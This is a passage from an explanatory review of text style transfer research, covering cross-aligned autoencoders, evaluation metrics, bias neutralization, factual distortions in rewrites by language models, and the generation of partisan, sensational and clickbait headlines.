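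Shen and colleagues' first remedy was the aligned autoencoder. It adds a discriminator D, which tries to tell from z alone which collection a sentence came from. Its loss is

L_adv = average of −log D(z₁) + average of −log(1 − D(z₂))

where D(z) is the estimated probability that z came from the first collection. The discriminator learns to make L_adv small. The encoder and generator learn to make L_rec − λ·L_adv small, so they gain when the discriminator does badly. If it can do no better than guess, the vectors from the two collections should have the same distribution, and the generator has to take the style from the label.

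In tests on reviews, the aligned autoencoder reversed the sentiment of only 48.3% of sentences. It left "i wouldn't bother" unchanged. Shen and colleagues suspect that small differences between the two sets of vectors remain and grow during generation, because each word affects the hidden state that produces the next.

Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, found a more basic problem in a similar model. Its encoder had learned to keep sentiment in the latent vectors in a form that the discriminator used in training could barely detect. That discriminator's accuracy at recognizing sentiment fell to 52.75% during training, close to guessing, but a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished vectors, reached 86.1%.

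### Comparing the rewrites themselves

Cross-alignment applies the test to the rewrites as well as to the latent vectors. One discriminator, D₁, compares real sentences in the first style with sentences rewritten into it, and another, D₂, does the same for the second style.

To get usable gradients, Shen and colleagues borrowed Hu and colleagues' method of feeding the generator a weighted blend of possible words instead of one chosen word. The weights are softmax(v/γ), where v is the list of raw scores for all the words at one step and γ is the temperature. Softmax makes every weight positive and the total 1. Shen and colleagues set γ to 0.001, so a word whose raw score is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, and the blend is usually very close to a single word.

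*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) supplied a second technique, designed to address a mismatch between how recurrent networks learn and how they write. In training, the network receives the correct previous word at every step, a method called teacher forcing. When it writes by itself, it receives its own previous output, and small errors can build up until its hidden states no longer resemble those from training. Lamb and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell the two modes apart by their sequences of hidden states, and trained the network to make those sequences look alike. Hidden states are continuous numbers, so gradients can pass through them.

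Shen and colleagues adapted this technique to style transfer. In their model, the teacher-forced sequence might come from a real tabloid headline, and the free-running one from a sober headline that the generator is rewriting in tabloid style. The aligned autoencoder in effect compares only the first state of each sequence. Comparing all the states also detects rewrites that start well but later drift from the target style.

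With a sober and a tabloid collection, one training step would go as follows:

1. The program picks a small random batch of headlines from each collection. The two batches have no connection with each other.
2. The encoder turns each headline into a content vector, using its true style label.
3. The generator reconstructs each headline under its true label, with teacher forcing. This gives the reconstruction loss and a sequence of hidden states, h, for each real headline.
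4. The generator starts again from the same content vectors with the labels swapped. It now receives its own blended outputs, which gives a sequence h̃ for each rewrite.
5. The discriminators estimate how likely each sequence is to come from a real headline. The loss for D₁ is the average of −log D₁(h₁) plus the average of −log(1 − D₁(h̃₂)), and the loss for D₂ has the same form.
6. The program adjusts the encoder and generator to reduce L_rec − λ(L_adv₁ + L_adv₂), with λ = 1.
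7. It adjusts each discriminator to reduce that discriminator's own loss, and starts again with new batches.

Suppose D₁ gives real headlines a 0.9 probability of being real and rewrites 0.2. Its loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.8, or about 0.33. If the rewrites improve until D₁ gives both 0.5, its loss rises to about 1.39. Because step 6 subtracts D₁'s loss from the loss that the encoder and generator are trained to minimize, this increase lowers theirs. No step compares a rewrite with a correct answer, because the collections don't contain one.

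### Changing the sentiment of restaurant reviews

The main test was to make negative sentences from Yelp restaurant reviews positive, and positive ones negative. Shen and colleagues counted reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer than three as negative, and gave every sentence the label of its review. Neutral sentences are more common in long reviews, so they left out reviews of more than ten sentences. They also dropped sentences of more than 15 words. That left 250,000 negative sentences and 350,000 positive ones.

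A separate classifier, 97.4% accurate on real sentences, checked whether each rewrite had the opposite sentiment. A program that copied every sentence would therefore score about 3%. People also rated the output of the two best models. In a further comparison, shown in the last column, they saw the original next to both rewrites and judged which, if either, kept the meaning and reversed the sentiment.

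| Method | Right sentiment (classifier) | Right sentiment (people) | Fluency, 1 to 4 | Overall success (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 23.2% | – | – | – |
| Aligned autoencoder | 48.3% | – | – | – |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 78.4% | 62.6% | 2.8 | 41.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | 83.5% | 70.8% | 3.2 | 41.0% |

Cross-alignment did far better than aligning the latent vectors alone, but part of the gain may have come from its discriminators. A conference reviewer of the paper by Shen and colleagues noticed that the aligned version used a simple feed-forward discriminator, while the cross-aligned version used convolutional ones, which are probably stronger. The published results don't show how much of the gain came from each change.

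Hu and colleagues' model was better at sentiment and fluency, but Shen and colleagues argue that theirs stayed closer to the original, and the samples they chose support this. Their model turned "my goodness it was so gross" into "my goodness was so awesome", while Hu and colleagues' model turned it into "my husband's steak was phenomenal". Shen and colleagues count the overall result as a win, but their lead was half a percentage point, or about two of the 463 sentences that people judged, which is effectively a tie. Both models failed on more than half the sentences. In one failure, the cross-aligned model kept the sentiment but changed the facts, turning "came here with my wife and her grandmother!" into "came here with my wife and her son!"

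The reviewer also thought sentiment was more a matter of content than of style. If so, even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the method can change style without changing content.

### Ciphers and shuffled sentences

Two further tests had known correct answers, so Shen and colleagues could score the output automatically. In the first test, the model was given 200,000 ordinary sentences from reviews and 200,000 different sentences in which a fixed code replaced words with made-up tokens. It had to decode the coded set without seeing any sentence in both forms.

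This is possible because a code that replaces each word with a token preserves which words tend to follow which. If "parking" often comes before "fees", the token for "parking" will often come before the token for "fees". Let M₁ and M₂ be tables of how often each word follows each other word in the two collections. Breaking the code means finding the rearrangement P of the vocabulary that minimises ‖PᵀM₁P − M₂‖². In general this is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. It is much easier when every word has a distinctive pattern of neighbours, as most words do in real language.

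Shen and colleagues scored the results with BLEU, which calculates what share of the single words, and of the two-, three- and four-word sequences, in an output also occur in a reference text. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. If the reference is "the council raised parking fees by 2%" and the output has "slashed" in place of "raised", the shares are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4. The output scores 49 out of 100 even though it has the opposite meaning. This matters less in a cipher test, because any wrong word there is a decoding error.

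The second test was to restore the order of shuffled sentences, again without pairs. The table gives BLEU scores for both tests, with the cipher results grouped by how much of the vocabulary was in code.

| Method | 20% in code | 60% in code | 100% in code | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 56.4 | 6.3 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Matching words by frequency | 74.3 | 17.8 | 1.2 | – |
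| Variational autoencoder | 79.8 | 44.6 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Aligned autoencoder | 81.0 | 50.7 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 83.8 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 26.1 |
| Translation model trained on pairs | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 64.6 |

When every word was in code, cross-alignment was the only method without pairs that worked at all. It also restored some of the word order, while the other methods without pairs did no better than copying. The paired model scored only 64.6 on the word-order test, partly because BLEU gives full marks to just one order even when a sentence has several acceptable ones.

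These results are the best evidence that matching two populations can recover individual pairs, but they come from the most favourable conditions. Both collections were random samples of the same reviews, so their content was certain to have the same distribution, and the word code changed the style without changing the content.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2018) later got somewhat weaker results from the method. In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators*, they ran the published code and scored 50.8 on the full cipher, though their sentiment accuracy of 79.5% was close to the original figure. They argue that a discriminator that only classifies whole sentences as real or fake gives the generator too little feedback, because it doesn't identify which word is wrong. They replaced it with a language model of the target style, which scores every word. This improved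 results slightly on the easier ciphers, for example from 70.1 to 74.1 when 60% of the vocabulary was in code, but not on the full cipher, where the score was 49.3.

*NAST* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared automated rewrites of Yelp sentences with human ones. Cross-alignment had a BLEU score of 17.9, while one of the paper's own systems reached 57.6. On changing formality, cross-alignment scored 3.2. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of such methods to the content vector, whose limited capacity makes it work poorly for long sentences.

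### Matching collections without matching sentences

Shen's concluding slide leaves open whether aligning distributions also matches individual sentences, and the design doesn't guarantee that it does. Suppose parking fees rise and fall equally often, and one number in the content vector records which happened. The encoder and generator could use a high number for a rise under the sober label and for a fall under the tabloid label. Every rise in a sober headline would then become a fall in the tabloid rewrite, and vice versa. The generator would still reconstruct every headline perfectly, the latent vectors would have the same distribution in both collections, and the rewrites would be ordinary tabloid headlines in the usual proportions.

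Using the same encoder and generator for both styles works against this, because they can probably learn one meaning for each number more easily than two. This is only a tendency, and none of the losses enforces it.

*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general weakness of matching distributions. For a bell curve with mean μ, moving every point x to 2μ − x changes nearly all the points but leaves the curve unchanged. Under mild conditions, every continuous distribution allows some rearrangement like this. The result for mixtures of Gaussians avoided the problem by allowing only stretching, rotating and shifting. A network can therefore scramble its inputs, convert them to the other style and still match the target distribution perfectly. Shrestha and colleagues show image converters of this type turning a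 handwritten 7 into a rotated picture of some other digit.

They also prove that a single paired example can be enough to rule out the wrong solutions if each input feature affects only certain output features, in a sufficiently distinctive pattern. The theorem concerns continuous data, so it doesn't establish that one paired headline would be enough for text.

### When the two collections differ in content

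If the two collections have different content distributions, training can push the rewriter towards changing the facts. Suppose 40% of the sober newspaper's parking stories report rises and 60% report falls, and in the tabloid these proportions are reversed. An accurate rewriter would turn the sober headlines into 40% misery and 60% joy. A discriminator could detect the mismatch because 60% of real tabloid headlines are misery, whereas a rewriter that reversed every story would match the tabloid's proportions exactly.

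Real styles and subjects are rarely independent. In *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024) note that praise for food tends to include "tasty" and praise for films "thrilling", and that one political question can provoke very different sentiments in different groups. Their theory lets content and style depend on each other, but it assumes that style affects less of a sentence than content does. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) also does not assume that they are independent, but it still requires styles with sufficiently different distributions, much like Proposition 1.

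The assumption fits political text even less well. Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018), in *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*, retrained the cross-aligned model on Facebook comments addressed to members of the US Congress, with the politician's party as the style. A classifier found the intended slant in 75.8% of the rewrites. However, the topic of these comments partly reveals their slant. The paper's examples are a demand to cut funding for "illegal immigrants" on the Republican side and support for gun control on the Democratic side. Training a model to make one population of comments look like the other therefore rewards changing the topic too.

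Prabhumoye and colleagues compared the cross-aligned model with their own method, which passes the sentence through a French translation. They showed people a rewrite from each and asked which better kept the commenter's intent. People chose the cross-aligned rewrite 14.6% of the time and the other 39.6%, and had no preference in the remaining cases. For longer sentences, including some from a separate test on the writer's gender, they chose the cross-aligned rewrite 12.5% of the time and the other 47.3%.

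Shen's slides list converting CNN's style into Fox News's as future work. Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) tried cross-alignment on headlines in *Learning to Flip the Bias of News Headlines*, after first examining how left-wing and right-wing news differ. They looked for the words that best separated the two sides, and did the same for positive and negative Yelp reviews. In the reviews, these were words such as "excellent" and "horrible". In the news, many were names, such as Maduro, Chechnya and the N.S.A., while emotional words such as "tragedy" and "oppressive" were about equally common on both sides. The differences appeared even though Chen and colleagues had collected the articles by event, so that both sides covered the same stories. With such data, a discriminator can use the names to tell the two sides apart, and the rewriter can then get past it by changing whom the headline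 is about.

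## Does changing the style leave the facts alone?

Rewriting also changes facts in restaurant reviews, which contain few political names. Among the samples that Shen and colleagues published, "i love the ladies here!" became "i hate the doctor here!", and an appetizer that was "very good and unique" became "very cold and not fresh whatsoever". The first rewrite looks like a malfunction. The second is fluent, negative and still about the appetizer, but it adds a claim about temperature.

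### Style and what a sentence asserts

Errors like the cold appetizer are hard to avoid because the original sentence contains no unfavourable fact, so the program has to add any specific complaint. A writer with the whole parking article could base a gloomy headline on the fee rise or a cheerful one on the free Sundays, but a program given only one sentence has no other facts to choose from.

Changing a sentence's formality can leave its facts alone. "Council raises parking fees 2%" and "The council has voted to increase parking charges by 2%" are either both true or both false. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, would reserve the term "style transfer" for changes that, like this one, produce a paraphrase, which excludes changes to sentiment and political slant. Troiano and colleagues include such attributes in their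 classification of styles because researchers have used them, but place them between style and content.

Another way to avoid the problem is to define content more narrowly. Subramanian and colleagues count as content only what does not depend on the attribute, so a change from "good" to "cold" need not be an error. By that standard, it is hard to say what went wrong when their system made an annoyed post sound relaxed by replacing "a speeding ticket" with "a haircut followed by a cold foot massage". Shen and colleagues asked judges which rewrite was "semantically equivalent to the source sentence with an opposite sentiment", which is nearly a contradiction.

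A system can change a text's formality without changing its facts, but it may change both. In a study by Krishna and colleagues, human judges accepted fewer than 25% of the rewrites from two leading systems for changing formality as paraphrases of the originals.

### Accuracy, content and fluency

Researchers usually score a rewriter on three things:

- **Attribute accuracy** is the share of rewrites that a classifier assigns to the target style.
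- **Content preservation** is usually a similarity score, such as BLEU, between the rewrite and either the original or a human rewrite.
- **Fluency** is usually perplexity, although odd sentences made of common words can get good scores.

According to *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019), the earliest studies, including those by Hu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, used accuracy as their only automatic measure. Of the 23 papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed, 15 measured content by counting shared word sequences and only 10 measured fluency.

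A system can do well on two of these measures by ignoring the third. A program that copies its input keeps the content and reads well, but never changes the style. A program that outputs "Misery for drivers" for every story produces fluent text in the right style, but loses the content. Adding a few tabloid words to the end of a sober headline may score well on both the classifier and BLEU, but the result reads badly.

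Averaging the scores can hide these failures. Krishna and colleagues built a deliberately useless system that copied 40% of its inputs and replaced the rest with random sentences in the target style. The table gives scores out of 100 for changing formality, with content measured by similarity to human rewrites.

| System | Accuracy | Content | Fluency | Combined after averaging | Combined for each sentence |
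|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy everything | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Copy or pick at random | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| Krishna and colleagues | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Human rewrites | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

The fifth column averages each measure over all the sentences and then takes the geometric mean of the three averages. On this score, the useless system narrowly beats a real one. The last column multiplies the three scores for each sentence before averaging:

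J = average of accuracy(x) · content(x) · fluency(x)

Each sentence gets a score of 0 or 1 for style accuracy, 0 or 1 for fluency, and a separate score for content, and the three are multiplied together. A copied sentence usually gets 0 for style accuracy and a random one gets a low content score, so the products are small.

Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, manipulated the scores in another way. They replaced each rewrite that a classifier assigned to the wrong style with a copy of the correctly styled rewrite most similar to the input. This could raise accuracy to 100% while BLEU stayed within its normal range of variation, even though the replacements were rewrites of different sentences. They recommend comparing rewrites with human ones instead, but the replacements also raised scores on that comparison. When they retrained several models from scratch,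 accuracy varied by up to 5 percentage points and BLEU by up to 8, so small differences between published systems mean little.

A more basic fault of similarity scores is that any change lowers them, whether it affects the style or the facts. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) introduces a test set of 500 rewrites to expose this. Each original had one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and one that stayed close to the original wording but contained a deliberate error. One original was "President of China lunches with Brazilian President". In the faulty version, he lunches with "the Brazilian first lady". In the good one, the two presidents "strengthen important ties over lunch", although that claim is not in the original.

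Across the whole set, the correlation between BLEU and human ratings of content was −0.17. For headlines with altered sentiment it was −0.82, so the rewrites that people thought most faithful tended to get the lowest BLEU scores. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, told what style change to expect, reached 0.82. On ordinary rewrites from earlier studies the gap was small, with 0.57 for BLEU and 0.64 for Llama. Pauli and colleagues suspect that good rewrites in those studies happened to resemble their originals.

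Using a language model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's scores with human ratings of English sentences whose sentiment a model had changed. The correlation was 0.92 for style but only 0.42 for content. An older measure based on sentence vectors reached 0.54 for content. Newer models may judge content better than GPT-4.

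### Can a vector be free of style?

Many early systems tried to keep style out of the content vector, but Subramanian and colleagues could still recover the sentiment from it. Their accuracy was 93.8% when training included no penalty for traces of style, 86.1% with a penalty, and still 85.2% with a penalty ten times larger.

*Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (2018) reports a better separation. Its content vector of 128 numbers revealed little about sentiment, while a separate style vector of 8 numbers predicted it with 97.4% accuracy on Yelp reviews. But *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (2021) found that the more thoroughly training removed style from a vector, the easier the style was to change and the less content survived. This is probably because one word often carries both style and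 content, as "cold" does when it both describes an appetizer and criticizes it.

A vector with no trace of style may still not hold the right content. Shen and colleagues' example of a round cloud of points illustrated that identifying the content from unpaired text requires further assumptions about how that content is distributed.

Subramanian and colleagues argue that a rewriter doesn't need this separation. Their system creates its own training pairs through back-translation. It rewrites a real sentence in another style, then learns to turn the rewrite back into the original. This worked better than penalizing traces of style, but the system still changed facts, as when it replaced the speeding ticket with a haircut.

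Krishna and colleagues create training pairs by paraphrasing. A model rewords every sentence as freely as it can, which removes much of the style. In their collection of 11 styles, a style classifier's accuracy fell from 88.9% on the originals to 42.5% on the paraphrases. A separate model for each style then learns to restore the originals from the paraphrases. To put a tweet into Shakespearean English, the system paraphrases it and gives the result to the Shakespeare model.

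When this system changed formality, judges accepted 76% of its rewrites as paraphrases, compared with 24% for the best earlier system. This is strong evidence that the earlier methods lost more meaning than the task required. But any meaning lost in the first step carries over into the second, as when a sentence about a machine made of "little straws of carbon" became "Machine made of straw."

### Learning from Wikipedia's editors

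Real pairs avoid some of this guesswork, because a person has decided what to change and what to keep. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2020) takes such pairs from Wikipedia edits made from 2004 to 2019 in which the editor cited the site's neutrality policy. It keeps edits that changed a single sentence, and leaves out spelling corrections, added references, and very small or very large changes. The resulting Wiki Neutrality Corpus has 181,496 pairs of sentences from before and after an edit. In one pair, "Go is the deepest game in the world" becomes "Go is one of the deepest games in the world."

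Pryzant and colleagues trained two systems on the 53,803 pairs in which the editor had changed or deleted just one word. The first, called Modular, has a detector that estimates the probability pᵢ that each word is biased. An editing network then adjusts its hidden state for that word:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + pᵢ · v

The network learns the vector v in training and uses it to mark words to change. A word with a probability near 0 keeps almost the same hidden state, and the network usually copies that word. The second system, Concurrent, finds and replaces words in one step.

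On 1,000 test sentences, Modular matched the human editor's sentence exactly 45.8% of the time and Concurrent 44.9%. Their BLEU scores were about 94, but leaving the biased sentence unchanged scores 91.3. Pryzant and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare each edited sentence with its original.

| Edited by | Change in bias (−2 to 2) | Change in meaning (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | −0.47 | 1.00 |
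| Concurrent | −0.42 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia's editors | −0.55 | 1.13 |
| Modular, partisan headlines | −0.51 | 1.17 |
| Concurrent, partisan headlines | −0.39 | 0.75 |

On the Wikipedia sentences, the human editors reduced bias more than either system, but they also changed the meaning more. Removing bias often requires changing a claim. For example, one editor turned a prediction about a new downtown into a report of its promoters' hopes by writing only that they "hope" it will bring something back.

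Neutralizing text correctly depends on the facts. In the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician", Modular changed "exposed as" to "described as". That is an improvement because "exposed" presents an opinion as an established truth. But if an audit had exposed a real fraud at a council, "described" would cast doubt on something proven. Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge that a better system would need fact-checking to tell these cases apart. Users can also choose which word Modular changes, with mixed results. It replaced "massacre" with "incident" when a user selected that word, and shortened "amid Russia scandal" to "amid Russia" when a user selected "scandal".

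### What current models change

Current models can rewrite text fluently from a short instruction, but they still change facts. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". A Claude Haiku model that was supposed to correct only the grammar reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" and added a claim that tension over the cars would last "until production costs are reduced".

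Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed the essays much more than the students' own revisions did, as measured by the distance between text vectors, even when told to make minimal edits. However, Pauli and colleagues found that a measure of this type had almost no correlation with human ratings of content when the style also changed, so the individual examples are more convincing than the distances. The models had also received an expert's comments on each draft, which may have prompted some of the changes.

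**Added claims** can include invented evidence. *CLEAR* (2025) examined arguments that Llama 3.1 had tried to improve, ten from each collection. Where the original cited references, the model added made-up ones. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

**Lost qualifications and changed certainty** are easier to count. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for the *New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. Across the five models in the main test, the share of rewrites with a different level of certainty ranged from 44% to 75%. Larger models did not solve the problem:

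| Model | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite. Some of the change may come from imitating journalism, since reporters drop qualifications too. However, the same judge found a change in certainty in only 23.9% of real news sentences about the same findings. This comparison is rough, because the journalists had more context and different aims. Paraphrasing without any request for a news style still changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the findings.

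These percentages are approximate because they depend on a judgment that people find difficult. Belem and colleagues checked the judge against 129 people, who agreed with each other only weakly. The judge's correlation with their average opinion was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. Newer models may do better.

Models can also make precise claims vaguer. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found that a rewriting model often put hedges in front of numbers, turning "30%" into "roughly 30%". In the parking story, "roughly 2%" would still be true but harder to prove wrong. Human annotators often disagreed about whether a rewrite had kept the meaning.

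Repeated rewriting can make errors worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% became more certain after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

Better instructions help somewhat. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the original. Together, these instructions reduced the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%, averaged across the models. The request to preserve certainty mainly evened out the errors, so models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them.

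## Can these methods write headlines that misrepresent an article?

These methods can produce headlines that misrepresent an article, and some have done so by accident. Researchers have used cross-alignment, reward-based training and guided decoding to make headlines more partisan, sensational or clickable, and some of the published examples assert or imply things that the original did not. It is harder to say how often this happens, because most of the experiments tested whether a headline was fluent, attractive or about the right subject, and a misleading headline could pass all three tests. Measuring the rate would require people to compare each headline with its article and judge whether it misleads.

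### Flipping a headline's political slant

Chen and colleagues wanted a program that could turn a headline with a left-wing slant into one about the same event with a right-wing slant, or the reverse. They suggest that an outlet could use it to adapt other outlets' articles to its own slant.

Chen and colleagues took their headlines from allsides.com, a site that lists news events, mainly in American politics, and links to articles on each event from the left, the centre and the right. The site rates whole outlets, so every article carries its outlet's rating. From 2,781 events between 2012 and 2018, they obtained 2,196 pairs of headlines, each with one from the left and one from the right, and kept 100 pairs for testing.

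Many of the headlines had little slant. Three professional editors examined the 100 test pairs and saw opposite slants in only 58. Slant in single sentences was also hard to detect with software. After the researchers balanced the number of articles from different outlets, a classifier identified the political side of 89% of whole articles but only 59% of single sentences, when guessing would give 50%.

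Chen and colleagues therefore added sentences from the articles to the training data, to give the cross-aligned autoencoder more examples of slanted writing. These sentences had no counterparts with the opposite slant, but cross-alignment doesn't need paired examples. When they trained the model on headline pairs alone, its output was mostly unreadable repetition, such as "the the the".

The full model rewrote all 200 test headlines, 100 in each direction. Three more editors compared the rewrites with the originals.

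| | Same event | Different event | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite slant | 83 | 17 | 4 | 104 |
| Same slant | 21 | 10 | 0 | 31 |
| Not sure | 23 | 33 | 9 | 65 |
| Total | 127 | 60 | 13 | 200 |

The model kept the event in 127 of the 200 rewrites and flipped the slant in 83 of those 127, or 65%. But the editors found only 73 of the 200 rewrites understandable, so at least ten of the 83 successes were not. The figure of 83 is also rough because the editors agreed poorly about slant. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29 for slant and 0.51 for whether the event had stayed the same. The figure also doesn't measure accuracy, because the editors compared headlines only with other headlines, not with articles.

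One of the headlines counted as a success changes what happened. The original, "John McCain urges republicans not to filibuster gun control", meant that the senator wanted his party to stop blocking a vote by prolonging the debate. The model wrote "John McCain has elected to avoid gun control." The editors judged this to be the same event with the opposite slant, but the slant changed only because the reported fact did, from McCain pressing for a vote to McCain staying away from the subject. The real headline from the right, "White House looks to salvage gun-control legislation", did not mention McCain.

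Chen and colleagues discuss this example and distinguish flipping bias from changing facts. News outlets often express bias by stressing the facts that support a claim and hiding those that don't. Flipping such bias honestly requires other true facts about the same event, so the researchers propose giving the program more articles about it.

Another rewrite changed the people in the story. "Lackluster Obama: change is hard, give me more time", about Barack Obama's nomination in 2012, became "Real GOP: debate is right, and more Trump." Donald Trump was not a candidate that year. The original came from the right, so the model was supposed to write a left-wing headline, but Chen and colleagues describe the result as pro-Trump. The editors still judged that the slant had flipped and that the event had changed.

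Automatic scoring did little to distinguish successful flips from unsuccessful ones. ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words or word sequences a text shares with a reference, gave the successful flips an average of 17 out of 100 and the unsuccessful ones 15.

### Rewarding sensational headlines

In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) also tried cross-alignment on Chinese headlines. They called the results "very poor", with many unknown words and little connection to the articles. Their own program writes a headline from the article's text, so it can draw on real facts. They argue that a headline, unlike a summary, needn't contain most of the important information and should above all make people want to read on.

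To measure sensationalism, they trained a classifier to distinguish headlines that had drawn many comments on the site Tencent News from plain ones written by a summarization program. On 100 test headlines, its labels matched the majority judgment of 11 human annotators 65% of the time. They then used the classifier's score as a reward to train the headline-writing program, raising the probability of headlines that scored better than expected.

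A classifier this crude can reward nonsense. One headline started sensibly with ten design principles for wearable devices and ended with "this message message pity introduction". It scored 0.99996 out of 1. Xu and colleagues therefore combined the reward with imitation of human headlines:

L = (1 − s) · L_reward + s · L_imitation

Here s is the classifier's score for the human-written headline of the same article. If that headline is already sensational, with an s of 0.9, the program mostly learns to imitate it. If it is plain, with an s of 0.2, the reward counts for 80% of the loss.

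Ten annotators judged the headlines for each of 50 articles. The table compares the results with those for headlines by an ordinary summarization program, a program that used a fixed mix of reward and imitation, and people. The last column gives single-word ROUGE scores for the whole test set.

| Headlines by | Sensational | Fluent | Words shared with the human headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization program | 42.6% | 80.0% | 34.5 |
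| Fixed mix | 51.8% | 79.4% | 35.1 |
| Adjusted mix | 60.8% | 79.4% | 34.3 |
| People | 57.8% | 80.6% | – |

By this measure, a program in 2019 could already write headlines about as sensational as human ones, with no measurable loss of fluency. The study did not test whether the headlines were accurate. Annotators judged only sensationalism and fluency, and Xu and colleagues relied on shared words to check relevance. A headline that reverses the facts can still score well on word overlap, as it can on BLEU.

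The published examples are mixed. For an article about a Nikon camera that left black spots on photos, the program put "In Serious Trouble!" in front of an accurate headline. The article mentions an official investigation, so the addition is hard to call false. For another article, the summarization program wrote about "the trap of economic recovery in India", but the sensational version replaced this warning with a hopeful question, "Will India become the next China?"

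In a third case, the summarization program wrote that a man had admitted cheating in an ice-bucket challenge, while the sensational program wrote that he had responded to the accusation by promising to donate a million yuan if anyone outdid him. These headlines leave such different impressions that at least one probably misrepresents the article. The paper doesn't include the article, so readers can't tell which.

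### Humour, romance and clickbait

*Hooks in the Headline* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) presents TitleStylist, a system that writes humorous, romantic or clickbait headlines for short summaries of news articles. It learns to write headlines from about 147,000 examples from the *New York Times* and CNN. At the same time, it learns to repair sentences in the chosen style after a program has deleted, blanked out or shuffled some of their words.

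The two tasks share an encoder and most of the decoder, but each has its own version of a few decoder components. To produce a clickbait headline, the system reads the summary with the shared encoder and writes the headline with the clickbait version of the decoder. The system never needs a clickbait headline paired with an article.

Three native speakers rated headlines for 50 summaries on a scale from 1 to 10.

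| Headlines | Relevance | Attraction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summarization model | 6.21 | 8.47 | 9.31 |
| Written by people | 5.89 | 8.93 | 9.33 |
| TitleStylist, humour | 5.87 | 8.93 | 9.29 |
| TitleStylist, romance | 5.86 | 8.87 | 9.14 |
| TitleStylist, clickbait | 5.83 | 9.29 | 9.44 |

The clickbait headlines were rated the most attractive and the most fluent of all, including those written by people. They scored 0.38 points lower on relevance than the plain model's headlines. Jin and colleagues explain that attractive headlines use more words from outside the article, which makes them somewhat less relevant. Human headlines scored only 0.06 points higher on relevance than the clickbait ones, a difference too small to be meaningful with 150 ratings for each kind of headline.

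Jin and colleagues cite the relevance scores as evidence that the clickbait headlines were not too exaggerated. But the judges rated how closely a headline related to the news, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy. One summary described Turkey's negotiations with the United States before the Iraq war and its wish to stop Iraqi Kurds from forming their own state. The humorous headline was "What if there is a war with Kurds?" The headline is relevant because the summary mentions Turkey, Kurds and a war, but that war was with Iraq. Another summary said that only a few crumbling remnants of the Berlin Wall survived, but the system generated a headline asking whether the wall "is still there?"

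"Clickbait" may also be too strong a word for this style. The system learned it from 500,000 headlines that included "Chilly, Dry Weather Welcomes 2010 to South Florida", which is an ordinary weather headline. Training on stronger clickbait might have produced more attractive but less relevant headlines.

### Replacing a sentence inside the article

The four researchers who had flipped the slant of headlines later rewrote sentences in the articles themselves. *Controlled Neural Sentence-Level Reframing of News Articles* (Chen, Stein and colleagues, 2021) defines a frame as the aspect of a subject that a text emphasizes. Their program can, for example, change a sentence about immigration from an economic frame to one about crime.

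The program takes three consecutive sentences and replaces the middle one with a new sentence that uses the chosen frame and fits between the other two. Some versions also receive the names of people, places and organizations from the deleted sentence. None receives the rest of that sentence, so the program has no access to the claim it is supposed to preserve.

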